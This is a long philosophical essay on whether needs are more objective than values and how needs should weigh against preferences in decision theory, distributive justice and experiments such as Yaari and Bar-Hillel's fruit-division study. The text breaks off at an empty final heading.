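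A realist can say the same about values. People may miss the truth about them through ignorance, habit or self-interest. Slave owners, for instance, disagreed with their slaves about whether slavery was wrong, but they had a financial interest in defending it. Some apparent disagreements about values are about other things, as when Ruth and her teachers disagree about whether an injection breaks a fast. There may also be less disagreement than the argument assumes, since the psychologist Shalom Schwartz has found much the same values in dozens of countries.

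Disagreement alone shows very little, but the dispute about ulcers ended in a way that many disputes about values don't. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and got an inflamed stomach, and later trials found that antibiotics cured most of the patients who carried it. Both sides knew what sort of result would count. Ruth and her brother already agree about insulin, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would change either one's mind. The argument from disagreement is much stronger for disputes like theirs, which remain after people have settled the other facts.

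The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that agreement about ethics would do little to show that values are objective. If scientists came to agree, he argued, the best explanation might be that they had found out how the world is, but agreement about ethics would have some other explanation. Putnam points out that Williams rejected the old arguments for separating facts from values but still sharply divided science from ethics.

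### Wiggins and Lowe on truth

Wiggins defends the view that value judgments can be true in *Needs, Values, Truth*, the collection that also contains his definition of need. He treats convergence on a belief as a mark of its truth only when we have to appeal to that truth to explain the convergence. People agree that 7 + 5 = 12 because, once they understand the numbers, there is nothing else to think. Wiggins says the same of the belief that slavery is unjust. By contrast, if everyone in a town admired the mayor because someone had drugged the water, we could explain their agreement without supposing that the mayor was any good.

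This is a good answer to Williams in the case of slavery. People who look closely at what slaves endured and stop repeating the usual excuses do seem to find nothing else to think but that slavery is wrong. A sceptic could reply that economics, war and changing sympathies explain the agreement just as well. There is also a danger of deciding that anyone who still disagrees can't have thought about it properly. Wiggins's test is less helpful with Ruth's fast, because thoughtful people who know all about it still disagree.

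Wiggins thinks that values, unlike mountains, depend on us, and he calls his view "sensible subjectivism". On a cruder subjectivism, "the joke is funny" means only that the speaker finds it funny. Ruth and her brother, arguing about the fast, would then each be describing their own state of mind, and they wouldn't be contradicting each other. Wiggins thinks a funny joke is one that merits amusement, and that people refine their sense of humour by arguing about which jokes do. This explanation is circular, since we can hardly say what amusement is without mentioning what is funny. But Wiggins wants to show how values and feelings depend on each other, not to define one in terms of the other. In *A Sensible Pragmatist Conception of Truth* (2022), Cheryl Misak describes the result as an account of truth that respects both human inventiveness and objectivity.

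If Wiggins is right, Ruth can be mistaken about whether her fast is worthwhile, so its value is objective in the same sense as her need for insulin. But values would still depend on how human beings in general are able to feel. The simplest biological needs do not depend on this, since roses needed water before anyone had feelings about them. Vital needs as Wiggins understands them may depend on it, however, because he ties harm to wellbeing.

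Wiggins also separates judging that something is good from deciding what one must do. It might be true both that the fast is admirable and that Ruth's life is precious, even if no single answer is right about which should give way. Some disagreements could then last forever even though there are truths about value.

Another sceptical objection comes from Mackie, who thought that objective values would be "queer", or unlike anything else we know of. Pölzler observes that this objection also applies to needs if they are supposed to give people reasons by themselves. It is puzzling how a fact about what somebody ought to do could be the same kind of fact as the average weight of a human brain. A sceptic who finds this puzzling can still accept that Ruth will die without insulin, but has to treat the reason to help her as no more objective than a value.

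In *Needs, Facts, Goodness, and Truth* (2005), Lowe takes the comparison with truth further by looking for parallels between reasoning about what to do and reasoning about what to believe. He holds that a reason for acting lies outside the person's mind, much as the rain outside makes it true that it is raining. Van Hooft (2007), reviewing the book that contains the essay, explains that Lowe thinks a good action corresponds to a need, and that the world contains needs as well as facts. "It was good to give Ruth insulin" would then be as objective as "Ruth needs insulin".

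But Lowe's view supports only the values that needs can account for. It can't show that the fast is worth keeping unless Ruth needs to keep it. We would also still have to say whose needs matter, since the tapeworm's needs don't.

### Copp's values standard

In *A Philosophy of Need*, Reader quotes Wiggins's complaint that a sensible person doesn't just try to satisfy as many of her preferences as possible. Such a person also asks what to prefer, what really matters and what she vitally needs. Wiggins puts the last two questions side by side, but one could think that the question about needs depends on the question about what matters.

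David Copp takes roughly this view in *The Normativity of Self-Grounded Reason* (2005). He proposes a "values standard", on which a rational person serves her values and seeks what she needs to remain able to serve them. His argument starts from the idea that an autonomous person governs herself, and that being rational is at least partly governing oneself well. Copp thinks a person's values belong to her "self-esteem identity", roughly the picture of herself on which her self-esteem depends, and that most of her other ends do not. Ruth would be ashamed of breaking her fast for a biscuit, but not of leaving a crossword unfinished. So when her values guide what she does, it is plausible that she is guiding herself.

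When he reprinted the essay, Copp (2007) contrasted his standard with two more familiar ones. Under the principle of instrumental reason, people should take the best means to their ends, whatever those are, so the principle gives Ruth's fast no priority over the biscuit. Under the principle of self-interest, people should pursue their own good. But Ruth may value her brother's good as much as her own, and she may value something that is bad for her.

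The second half of the values standard explains why people with very different values have reason to seek the same things. Ruth can't keep next year's fast if she dies this week, so her own religious values give her a reason to take insulin. Her brother would rather spend the year sailing, but he has to eat and sleep to do it. In *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?*, Copp (2010) similarly argues that we need to live together peacefully and productively to achieve a wide range of things we might value. In *Social Glue and Norms of Sociality* (2015), he adds that people need at least small social groups to survive and to find affection and friendship.

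Copp discussed reason and needs in "Reason and Needs" (1993) and added autonomy in "Rationality, Autonomy, and Basic Needs" (2001). Under the values standard, autonomy explains why a person should serve her values, and her values explain why she should look after her needs.

The standard seems right about Ruth, and it gives her brother something better to say than that her fast is pointless. It works less well for people whose values don't require them to go on living. A martyr who cares only about dying for a cause can fulfill that value without eating. Someone with severe depression may value nothing for months. We would normally think that both still need to eat, so the values standard at best explains when needs give a person reasons, not when she has needs.

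One might also doubt that values should have so much authority. Hubin, in *Desires, Whims and Values*, notes that if all our reasons came from our values, we would have no reason to act on an innocent whim, such as walking home by the canal. Copp could probably allow for whims, since he says only that rationality is *partly* self-government. A more serious difficulty is that people's values can fail to match their physical and emotional needs. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, considers this objection to theories on which a good life consists in realising one's values. If a dancer values being thin, we can tell her that she needs to eat in order to dance. But if a businessman values only his work, and it goes very well without any friends, it is harder to find a value of his that requires friends.

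The values standard also supports the objectivity of values less than it may seem to, because it is about the values a person actually holds, which Copp admits can be unwise. If Ruth lost her faith and took up sailing, her values would change, but she would still need insulin. Copp may be right that this need has authority over her only because of what she values. But almost anything she might come to value would give it the same authority, so the need is more stable than any of the values that give it authority.

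Ruth's values give her a reason to get insulin, but they don't give anyone else a reason to supply it. Copp accepts that it is contingent whether a person's values give her enough reason to do what morality requires. In one of his examples, Gyges, who values love and power, plots to depose the king, and his values may well favour the plot.

Copp bases moral truth on the needs of a society as a whole, whereas Miller's societal needs belong to the people in it. Copp's societal needs include physical integrity, cooperation, internal harmony and peace with neighbouring societies. Roughly, he thinks torture is wrong if the moral code that would best help a society meet its needs prohibits it. He contrasts such a code with "moon-love", an invented rule that everyone must go dancing outdoors at midnight when the moon is full. Moon-love doesn't justify anything because it doesn't solve any problem.

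Copp's view would make some values objective by basing them on needs. In the review *Morality in a Natural World*, Gampel doubts that the things Copp lists are the main needs of societies. Gampel also asks what follows if a society does best by teaching its members that outsiders don't matter, as many societies seem to have done. Copp would have to say either that the teaching is true for such a society or that the society would have done better without it, and the second answer depends on a lot of history.

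### Needs that come from commitments

Ruth's brother can find gardening boring without thinking that a friend who gives her life to it is mistaken. This raises a puzzle for realists that is slightly different from the one about disagreement. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* asks why two people don't see the same thing if they are both looking at a world that already contains values. A possible answer is that some things objectively matter to one person and not to another.

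Fardell develops an answer of this kind in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction* (2022). Like other writers, Fardell holds that absolute needs are inescapable and don't depend on what a person thinks. Fardell adds that what a person needs must be necessary for its own sake, not only as a means to something else.

Most philosophers add that absolute needs are the same for everyone, that they cover only a modest standard of living, and that other people have some duty to help meet them. Fardell thinks these conditions fit one kind of absolute need but not "personal needs", which are what a person's commitments require of her. Personal needs can be hers alone and can make up a large part of a good life, and other people don't necessarily have a duty to meet them.

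Suppose a cellist called Clara loses her hearing at 40. She has savings, friends and good health, so by the standards of Doyal and Gough most of her needs are met. Her friends suggest that she travel. If wellbeing comes in amounts we can add up, they may be right. If playing added 40 points a year to her wellbeing and travelling adds 45, she will be better off than before. Fardell calls this view "structural monism" and argues that it misdescribes how many people understand their own lives. Clara may enjoy travelling very much and still think that no number of trips could replace the cello.

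An obvious objection is that Clara only needs to play because she chose to be a musician. Frankfurt said that when someone needs a thing only because he desires it, the need is "his own concoction". Fardell agrees that this is true of hobbies, and of careers that people have simply "set upon", in Joseph Raz's phrase. But people also find themselves with commitments they can't drop at will. Clara might have taken up the cello at eight because the school had a spare one, and found by twenty that she could not treat it as one occupation among others. Painting or gardening can also be irreplaceable for some people, even though others do it for fun and could easily do something else.

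Fardell's evidence comes mainly from experience. People sometimes feel that they *must* do something even though morality doesn't require it, which Williams called practical necessity. This differs from being unable to put one's hand into a meat grinder because of an overwhelming aversion. Clara thinks the demand to play has authority over her, and on a lazy day she could easily ignore it. Her belief in that authority also separates her from the addicts in Frankfurt's account. A smoker may be unable to stop wanting cigarettes yet not think that anything worthwhile requires him to smoke.

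But the feeling can mislead, and people can have commitments they haven't noticed. Clara may find after a year that she needed to make music, and can do so by composing, as Beethoven did when he was deaf. Or she may find that she needed to make something, and take up pottery. Fardell allows commitments to be as general as "creative expression" or as specific as one particular work, so we can't tell what Clara has lost just by knowing that she can't hear the cello.

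On this theory, feeling a commitment isn't enough to make it real. Fardell suspects that a commitment is real because of the person's actual psychology, body and circumstances, including drives towards things like understanding, artistic creation and technical mastery, but leaves the theory open to other explanations. The theory also allows for people who have no commitments at all.

If Fardell is right, needs and values differ much less sharply than they seemed to. The need to make music varies from person to person, as values are supposed to, but Clara can be wrong about hers, as people can be about other needs. Ruth's fast could be a need of the same kind, as it could also be by Frankfurt's test. If so, her doctor could not settle the matter by saying that she needs insulin and merely values the fast.

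This does blur the line between needs and values in Clara's case, but partly because Fardell has given up what made needs politically useful. On Fardell's account, nobody has to pay for Clara's concerts, and personal needs are not normally a suitable standard for public policy. Whether something counts as a personal need also seems to depend on whether it is worth doing, at least for that person. A man who felt just as strongly that he must count the bricks in every wall he passed might have a commitment or a compulsion, and deciding which requires a judgement about value.

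### Are needs easier to settle?

Someone who accepts all this could still say that disputes about needs are easier to settle than disputes about values. Perhaps there are true values, but nobody knows how to test for them, whereas a doctor can test for diabetes. This would not make needs more objective in the strict sense, but being able to settle a dispute may matter more than objectivity to people who have to make decisions together.

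Vitamin D illustrates this reply well. McLeod uses it as an example of something people need for their welfare even when going without it wouldn't kill them. A child who gets too little can develop rickets, which softens the bones and bows the legs. Doctors long disagreed about whether bad air, bad food or bad heredity caused rickets. Around 1920, researchers in Vienna and Berlin treated children with cod liver oil or ultraviolet light and saw on X-rays that their bones were healing, which was evidence that people could examine whatever their religion or politics.

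They could settle the matter in this way because everyone agreed that soft bones were bad for children, even if the claim that children need vitamin D is partly a claim about value. Evidence settles less when the benefit is less obvious. Experts still disagree about how much vitamin D healthy adults need, partly because they disagree about which small improvements would be enough to count.

Many people would say that human beings also need meaning in their lives. Psychologists can ask people how meaningful their lives feel, then see whether those with low scores are more likely to become depressed or ill. If they are, that is some evidence that people need to *feel* that their lives have meaning, and it could give a nursing home a reason to let its residents keep a garden. But it doesn't show whether people whose lives feel meaningful have the meaning they need.

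In Greek myth the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that, out of pity, they also gave him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. Taylor thought Sisyphus's life would then have meaning in the only way any life does. Wiggins disagreed, because people deciding how to live look for something worth wanting, not just something to want. The happy Sisyphus would score very high on a questionnaire, but Taylor and Wiggins could both accept the score and still disagree about whether he has what he needs.

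## Whether needs should come before preferences in decision theory

People can agree about what Ruth needs and still disagree about how much her needs should count when she or somebody else has to choose. Decision theory studies how a rational person chooses, and in its standard form, Ruth's needs count exactly as much as she prefers to have them met.

### One ranking for everything

The theory starts from a single ranking of a person's options in order of preference. It can include anything Ruth cares about, such as insulin, the fast, her brother's happiness or a cup of tea. A utility function then gives each option a number, higher for the options she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to make these numbers show *how much* a person prefers one thing to another.

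Suppose next week could go in three ways:

- A: Ruth runs out of insulin.
- B: She has insulin and stays at home.
- C: She has insulin and goes on a pilgrimage.

She prefers C to B, and B to A. We ask her for the largest risk of A she would accept to try for C rather than have B for certain. Suppose she says one in 100,000. If A has a utility of 0 and C has a utility of 1, then B must have a utility of 0.99999, which is the average of 0 and 1 weighted by their chances. Almost all of the difference in utility between A and C is therefore the difference between running out of insulin (A) and staying at home (B).

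Ruth's need therefore appears in the numbers only as a very strong preference. A diabetic who cared only about the pilgrimage might put B very close to A. He would not be irrational under the theory, although he needs insulin as much as she does.

Averages like this one are called expected utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can represent a person as maximising expected utility exactly when her preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms. The first three require, roughly, that she can compare any two options, that her ranking never goes round in a circle, and that she ignores whatever two gambles have in common when she chooses between them. The fourth is continuity:

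If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p, from 0 to 1, such that {pA, (1 − p)C} ∼ B.

Here "A ≼ B" means she likes B at least as much as A, "∼" means she likes two things equally, and the braces stand for a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. In words, however bad an outcome is, she would accept a small enough risk of it for a chance at something slightly better than what she has.

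Many people reject this at first, saying they would not accept any chance of losing their life in return for $10. But as the encyclopedia points out, the same people would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though a car might hit them. This doesn't prove that they are right to cross, but someone who never took such risks could hardly leave the house.

### Preferences and claims on other people

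Even if preferences should guide Ruth's own choices, they may not determine what she can ask of others. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) considers the standards we use to compare benefits and losses to different people. He calls a standard subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise.

Scanlon imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man prefers the monument to the food, so by a subjective standard his claim to help with the monument should be at least as strong as his claim to help with getting enough to eat. Scanlon disagrees. The man's neighbours have a strong reason to give him bread if he asks for it, but if he asks for marble, they can reasonably tell him that the monument is his own project.

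Scanlon uses "urgency" to mean the strength of a person's claim on others for help. In his example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man cares more about the monument than about eating well, but his claim to help with getting enough food is more urgent than his claim to help with the monument.

One might object that if we care about the man, we should care about what matters most to him. That would be a good reason for a close friend to buy him some marble. But Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, denies that one idea of wellbeing can guide a person's own decisions, guide a benefactor and also settle what people owe one another. Unlike the friend, a town council has to justify its spending to everyone whose request it turns down.

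Utility functions alone can't settle the matter. Suppose the man and a hungry neighbour rank everything in the same order and accept all the same gambles. His options might range from torment to ecstasy while hers range from bad to slightly less bad. A utility function measures the strength of a preference only relative to the same person's other preferences, so we need a further assumption to say that he wants marble more than she wants bread.

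It is harder to say what would justify an objective standard. Scanlon thought that we do use one, but that the reasons for using it seemed "inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning could become circular if, for example, we said that food is more urgent than marble because people owe each other food, and then said that they owe each other food because it is urgent.

In the later lecture, Scanlon accepts that the measures of wellbeing we use in moral argument are shaped by ideas about what people owe one another. The measures proposed by Rawls and Sen, for example, cover only the parts of a life that social institutions have a responsibility to provide for. Urgency can therefore be objective in Scanlon's sense and still depend on judgements of value. Appealing to harm doesn't remove this dependence. Hunger will damage the man's body whatever he thinks of his diet, but his neighbours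 still have to judge how much they should give up to prevent the damage.

### Putting needs strictly first

If needs are more urgent than preferences, the simplest rule would give them lexical priority, so that the smallest gain in meeting needs beats any gain in anything else. Words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, by the second letter only if the first letters match.

Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, gives a precise version for "important" and "trivial" goods, which we can adapt. Each option gets a score n for how well it meets a person's needs and a score v for everything else she values. Then (n₁, v₁) is at least as good as (n₂, v₂) if and only if

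1. n₁ > n₂, or
2. n₁ = n₂ and v₁ ≥ v₂.

Suppose Ruth's week A scores (0, 0), week B scores (1, 0) and week C scores (1, 10). A gamble with a chance p of A and otherwise C has average scores of 1 − p for needs and 10(1 − p) for preferences. If p is above zero, even by one in a trillion, the gamble's score for needs is below 1, so B is better. If p is zero, the gamble is the same as C, which is better than B. No value of p makes the gamble and B equally good, so lexical priority violates continuity.

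This does not make lexical priority incoherent. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a 1954 theorem by Hausner. If we give up continuity but keep the other axioms, we can still compare gambles by their expected utilities, but each utility becomes a list of numbers, and we compare the lists lexically.

Using lists also works better than calling an unmet need infinitely bad. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that would all cure a patient but might also kill him, with probabilities of death of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should choose the safest. But any positive chance of an infinite loss has an infinite expected loss, so if death is infinitely bad, all three medicines are equally bad. With lists, the safest medicine ranks first because it has the best score for survival.

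A problem arises when Ruth has to choose between a slightly safer week at home and a much better one on the pilgrimage. Suppose her chance of running out of insulin is 10 in a million at home and 11 in a million on the pilgrimage, perhaps because her bag might get lost.

| | Average score for needs | Average score for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.999990 | 0 |
| Pilgrimage | 0.999989 | about 10 |

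Under lexical priority, she has to stay at home, because her score for needs is higher there by one part in a million. That would be true even if the pilgrimage were worth ten billion points instead of ten. Her values would matter only if two options carried exactly the same risk, which almost never happens. She would also have to spend her savings on a third refrigerator for her insulin, and then a fourth, as long as each made her even slightly safer.

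A similar dispute concerns public policy. Some philosophers recommend lexical utilities for decisions about climate catastrophe, but H. Orri Stefánsson objects that such rules are far too sensitive to trivial differences in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of these rules replied in 2025, and that the rules may still be useful to people with little information. Nebel reports that Rawls, who gave basic liberties lexical priority in his theory of justice, also wrote that in general "a lexical order cannot be strictly correct".

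### A threshold or a heavy weight

One repair lets Ruth ignore very small risks. Smith favours a version of this, and *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) also argues that lexical priorities can give acceptable guidance in a risky world. Suppose Ruth may ignore any extra risk below 10 in a million, while any extra risk above that outweighs everything else she values. She can then go on the pilgrimage, which adds a risk of 1 in a million.

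Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that thresholds lead to paradox. Suppose two trips would each add 6 in a million to Ruth's risk. She may take either one, whether or not she takes the other. But together they add about 12 in a million, so she may not take both. Huemer finds it hard to believe that two acceptable choices could add up to an unacceptable one. The alternatives he considers are no better. If every risk counts, Ruth can hardly do anything. If needs come first only when she is certain to run out of insulin, their priority will almost never apply.

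Nebel's threshold is more flexible. A large enough advantage in the important goods outweighs any loss of trivial ones. A smaller advantage outweighs a small loss, but if the loss is large, neither option is better and a person may choose either. This avoids the conclusion that Ruth must stay at home. But the pilgrimage is never the *better* choice if it is even slightly riskier, however wonderful it would be. Nebel admits that the theory may be too permissive when the chances are tiny.

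The other repair is to keep continuity and give needs a heavy but finite weight. We could add the two scores together after multiplying the score for needs by a large number w:

U = w × n + v

If w is 1,000,000, the expected utility is 999,990 for staying at home and about 999,999 for the pilgrimage, so Ruth should go. If the pilgrimage added 100 in a million to her risk, she would lose about 100 points to gain 10, so she should stay at home. She breaks even at an added risk of about 10 in a million, which is the one in 100,000 she originally said she would accept.

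If needs have only a finite weight, enough small benefits can outweigh a need. If a pleasant evening is worth one point and Ruth's insulin is worth a million, then a million and one pleasant evenings are worth more than her insulin. Smith mentions a way to avoid this, which is to make each additional small thing count for less. If one headache has a badness of 1, two have a badness of 1½, three have a badness of 1¾ and so on, no number of headaches is as bad as a death with a badness of 2. But the third person's headache then counts only a quarter as much as the first person's, which seems unfair.

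The unfairness disappears if one person has all the headaches or pleasant evenings. Ruth can fit only so many evenings into her life, so her score for everything besides insulin has a limit. If that limit were 100,000, giving insulin a weight of a million would always put it first when the outcomes were certain, while still letting her take small risks. A heavy weight therefore seems better than a threshold for one person's choices. It also avoids the threshold's odd jump, where a risk of 9.9 in a million is ignored but a risk of 10.1 in a million outweighs everything else combined.

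However, someone has to choose the weight. If we work it out from Ruth's own choices, it is only the strength of her preference, which standard decision theory already includes. If her doctor sets it higher than her choices imply, the doctor is judging how much risk a pilgrimage is worth, and knowing what happens to a diabetic without insulin doesn't settle that.

### The scholars' library

A heavy weight also shouldn't apply to everything people call a need. Griffin's scholars would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. If the equipment would lower their risk of heart disease only slightly while the extension would transform their work, the extension seems a sensible choice. Lexical priority would give them the equipment for even the smallest gain in health. Frankfurt warned in *Necessity and desire* that needs should not always come first. A novelist who goes short of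 sleep for months to finish a book isn't necessarily making a mistake.

The scholars, like the man with the monument, would give up something they need for a project of their own. Griffin can still be right about what they should do with their money, and Scanlon about who should be given money. If a donor gives the scholars £100,000 to spend on themselves, they should decide how to spend it, because it is their health and their work. If the donor is instead choosing between their library and a clinic for a poor village, the scholars can't strengthen their claim by pointing out how much of their own health they would give up for books.

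The case is harder if the man's neighbours give him money for food every week and he spends it all on marble. Next week he is as hungry as before. If only his hunger matters, they should give him money again, and they will end up paying for the monument. They could give him bread instead, but he might sell it. We could say that he has used up his claim to their help, or that nobody should starve because of a foolish choice, but both answers rely on more than the fact that he needs food.

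### Sharing too little food

Putting needs before preferences doesn't help when there isn't enough to meet everyone's needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who need 1,000 and 500 more kilocalories a day than they get, when there are only 600 kilocalories to share.

We could divide the food in proportion to their claims. Amal's claim is twice Beth's, so Amal gets 400 kcal and Beth gets 200. This leaves Amal 600 kcal short of an adequate diet and Beth 300 short, which may seem unfair because Amal's shortfall is still twice as large.

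We could instead leave them equally short. Their claims add up to 1,500 kcal, so dividing 600 kcal between them leaves them 900 short in total, or 450 each. Amal would get 550 and Beth would get 50.

Which of these divisions treats them equally depends on whether we measure the shortfall in kcal or as a percentage of need. Suppose Amal does heavy work and needs 3,000 kcal a day, while Beth needs 1,500. A shortfall of 450 kcal is then 15% of what Amal needs and 30% of what Beth needs. The proportional division looked unfair because it left unequal gaps, but here it gives Amal 2,400 kcal and Beth 1,200, so each gets exactly 80% of what she needs.

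People also differ in how much they benefit from the same food. Suppose an illness means that Amal absorbs only half of what she eats. To keep the shortfalls as equal as possible, we would have to give her all 600 kcal, and she would still be 700 kcal short, while Beth would be 500 short. In medicine, following a rule like this could mean spending everything on a few very ill patients whom treatment can hardly help. It could even mean withholding help from some people just to stop them from getting further ahead.

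One could instead minimize total unmet need. Beth, who absorbs everything, would then get the 500 kcal she is missing, and Amal would get the remaining 100 and absorb 50. This is efficient, but it neglects the person who needs help most.

Roger Crisp, writing about Britain's National Health Service, proposed a compromise called weighted priority, which favours needier people but still takes account of how much we can help them. We multiply the reduction in each person's need by a factor that reflects how needy they were at the start. If Amal's factor is 2 and Beth's is 1, meeting 100 kcal of Amal's need counts for as much as meeting 200 kcal of Beth's.

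| Rule | If both absorb everything | If Amal absorbs half |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to claims | Amal 400, Beth 200 | Amal 400, Beth 200 |
| Shortfalls as equal as possible | Amal 550, Beth 50 | Amal 600, Beth 0 |
| Least unmet need in total | Any division that wastes nothing | Amal 100, Beth 500 |
| Weighted priority, 2 to 1 | Amal 600, Beth 0 | Any division that wastes nothing |

With fixed factors, weighted priority gives Amal all the food if both women absorb everything, because each kcal counts double when she gets it. She ends up 400 short and Beth 500 short, so Beth, who started out better off, is now worse off. We could avoid this by lowering Amal's factor as she gets closer to what she needs. If the factors always matched the women's current shortfalls, Amal would get 550 and Beth 50, the same split as making their shortfalls equal.

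Weighted priority lets small needs add up, as a heavy but finite weight does. If enough people have minor headaches, curing them will count for more than giving one person a kidney transplant. Crisp responds with a threshold, so that trivial needs are met only after serious ones. He admits that where to set it is "the key question any proponent of this view must answer". Another problem is that two people with the same injury may get different treatment because one of them costs less to treat.

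Springhorn (2021) argues in *On the measurement of need-based justice* that the same shortfall can be more or less unjust, depending on whether anyone could have avoided it. So we can't tell whether anyone has treated Amal and Beth unjustly just from how short of food they are. Their being 900 kcal short is a misfortune if there is no other food within reach, but an injustice if a neighbour has 900 kcal more than he needs. Springhorn's own measure favours equal satisfaction of needs when there is not enough for everyone, partly because Springhorn assumes that losing something is a greater burden for people who are already worse off.

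The encyclopedia concludes that no rule for dividing scarce things according to need is uniquely defensible. This seems right. A nutritionist could tell us how much food each woman needs, how much she absorbs and what will happen to her if she gets less, and all of these facts could be objective. But we would still have to decide how much weight to give to Amal's greater hunger and how much to the fact that the food does her less good.

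## What experiments show about how people weigh needs against tastes

Researchers have asked members of the public to make choices like the one between Amal and Beth. In one such study, *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave some people a problem about needs and others a problem about tastes, with the same numbers in both.

### Grapefruit and avocados

A shipment of 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados has to be divided between Jones and Smith. Doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, the more the better, and they can't trade afterwards. What would be a just division?

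The avocados should probably go to Smith, since Jones can't use them. If Jones then gets all the grapefruit, he gets 1,200 mg and Smith gets 600 mg, for the largest possible total of 1,800 mg. If Jones gets only eight grapefruit, each man gets 800 mg, but the total falls to 1,600 mg.

In the version about tastes, Jones loves grapefruit and would pay up to $1.00 a pound for it, but detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. If we count each fruit as a pound, the numbers are the same as before, with cents in place of milligrams.

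Most of the respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, aged 18 to 23, who answered one of these questions at the end of their entrance examination. They had five minutes to choose a division from a list or write their own.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8% | 9% |
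| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 8% | 24% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 2% | 35% |

Most people gave the men equal amounts of the vitamin, but far fewer tried to give them equal satisfaction. The gap widened when Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered Smith's figure from 50 to 20, which meant that he metabolized the fruit less well in the version about needs and liked it less in the version about tastes. In the needs version, 82% of 146 people now gave Smith eight of the grapefruit, so that each man still got the same amount of the vitamin. In the tastes version, only 6% of 102 people gave Smith eight, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit.

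This matters because the two versions are identical in terms of utility. Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared nine rules for dividing goods, including maximising total utility, helping the worse-off person as much as possible, and several models of bargaining. All nine give the same answer in both versions, so none can match what people chose in both. The respondents evidently cared what the fruit was for, as Scanlon would expect.

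However, some of the difference may come from the units. Equal milligrams of a vitamin are easy to understand, but it is less clear that two people who would each pay $8 for their fruit enjoy it equally. Mentioning prices may also have made people think of a market, where things go to whoever will pay most.

People can also answer differently when the numbers are identical and both versions are about needs. In another of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's questions, both men needed something from the avocados, though the possible combinations of benefits were the same as in the original problem. Only 37% of 110 people chose equal benefits. Another 38% split the avocados evenly and gave Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith couldn't use, although Jones then benefited twice as much. People seem to care about how the useful things themselves are shared, as well as about needs. The original comparison is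 still good evidence that needs matter, because the fruit and the possible divisions were the same in both versions.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tried a version in which the men believed that they would get these amounts of the vitamin, but nobody knew how much the fruit contained. If only facts about needs mattered, people would have no reason to treat the men differently. But 51% of 145 people gave each man what he believed was 800 mg, and only 34% split everything equally. So people may distinguish needs from tastes without always distinguishing needs from beliefs about needs.

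### Favouring needs without always putting them first

Respondents did not always favour equalising needs when one person would lose far more than the other gained. When Smith got only 9.1 mg from each fruit, meeting both people's needs equally left Jones with two grapefruit. If Jones kept all 12 instead, he would have 1,000 mg more and Smith would have 91 mg less. Only 38% of 52 people chose the equal division, though it was still the most popular answer.

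Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, reviews experiments and surveys and finds that people treat needs as special but do not give them absolute priority. For example, they will leave some needs unmet for a large enough gain in efficiency. In one experiment, people dividing prescription medicine gave extra to those who had contributed more to a task, even if those contributors had no use for the extra medicine and somebody else went without. People gave more weight to need after a flood than in normal conditions.

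The relationship between the people in the story also matters. Miller reports an experiment in which asking German high school students to divide money *justly* made them give more weight to need between acquaintances, but less between close friends. Miller suggests that generosity may lead friends to ignore what each deserves, and that thinking about justice makes this less likely. If so, people sometimes favour the needy for reasons other than justice.

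### Four reasons to need firewood

Bauer, Romann and colleagues (2023) studied which needs people think matter most. In *Winter is coming*, they asked 100 German adults to imagine four people who needed firewood. The first would probably fall dangerously ill without it. The second would feel cold, which the local community thought incompatible with a life of dignity. The third needed wood to take part in social life, because everyone had to bring some to heat the community centre. The fourth needed it to heat a studio for making art. The researchers classed these as needs for survival, decency, belonging and autonomy.

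Participants rated how much each person needed the wood, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (absolutely). The average ratings were 6.8 for survival, 6.0 for decency, 4.1 for belonging and 3.3 for autonomy. Ninety-two of the 100 gave survival the highest rating. Participants agreed much less about the studio. About 13% said the artist didn't need the wood at all, and about 6% said he absolutely needed it.

In a second study, 200 people divided 1,000 logs between two of these characters at a time. They knew that this was only about enough for one person, and that the bad outcome was more likely the less wood someone got. Someone who gave survival strict priority would therefore give all the wood to the person who might fall ill. On average, that person got about 733 logs and the artist got 267. Participants gave all the wood to the person with the more basic need in only 80 of 2,400 decisions.

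The decisions were also fairly consistent with each other. On average, the person in danger got 167 more logs than someone who would feel cold, who got 219 more than someone who would miss social life, who got 49 more than the artist. These gaps add up to 435 logs, close to the 465-log gap when the person in danger was compared directly with the artist. This suggests that people had a rough scale of importance in mind and were not guessing.

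Participants considered work as well as need. When the person with the more basic need had chopped 200 logs and the other had chopped 800, the needier person's lead in logs received shrank by about 135. But when both needed the wood to survive, participants gave the one who had chopped less almost as much as the other.

The studio's place at the bottom of this ranking doesn't show that people care least about autonomy in Doyal and Gough's sense, which is much more basic than being able to use a studio in winter. Some participants may not have thought of the studio as a need. Yaari and Bar-Hillel raise a similar doubt about whether a sculptor who requires very expensive materials has a need, a taste or something else.

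### The smoker's firewood

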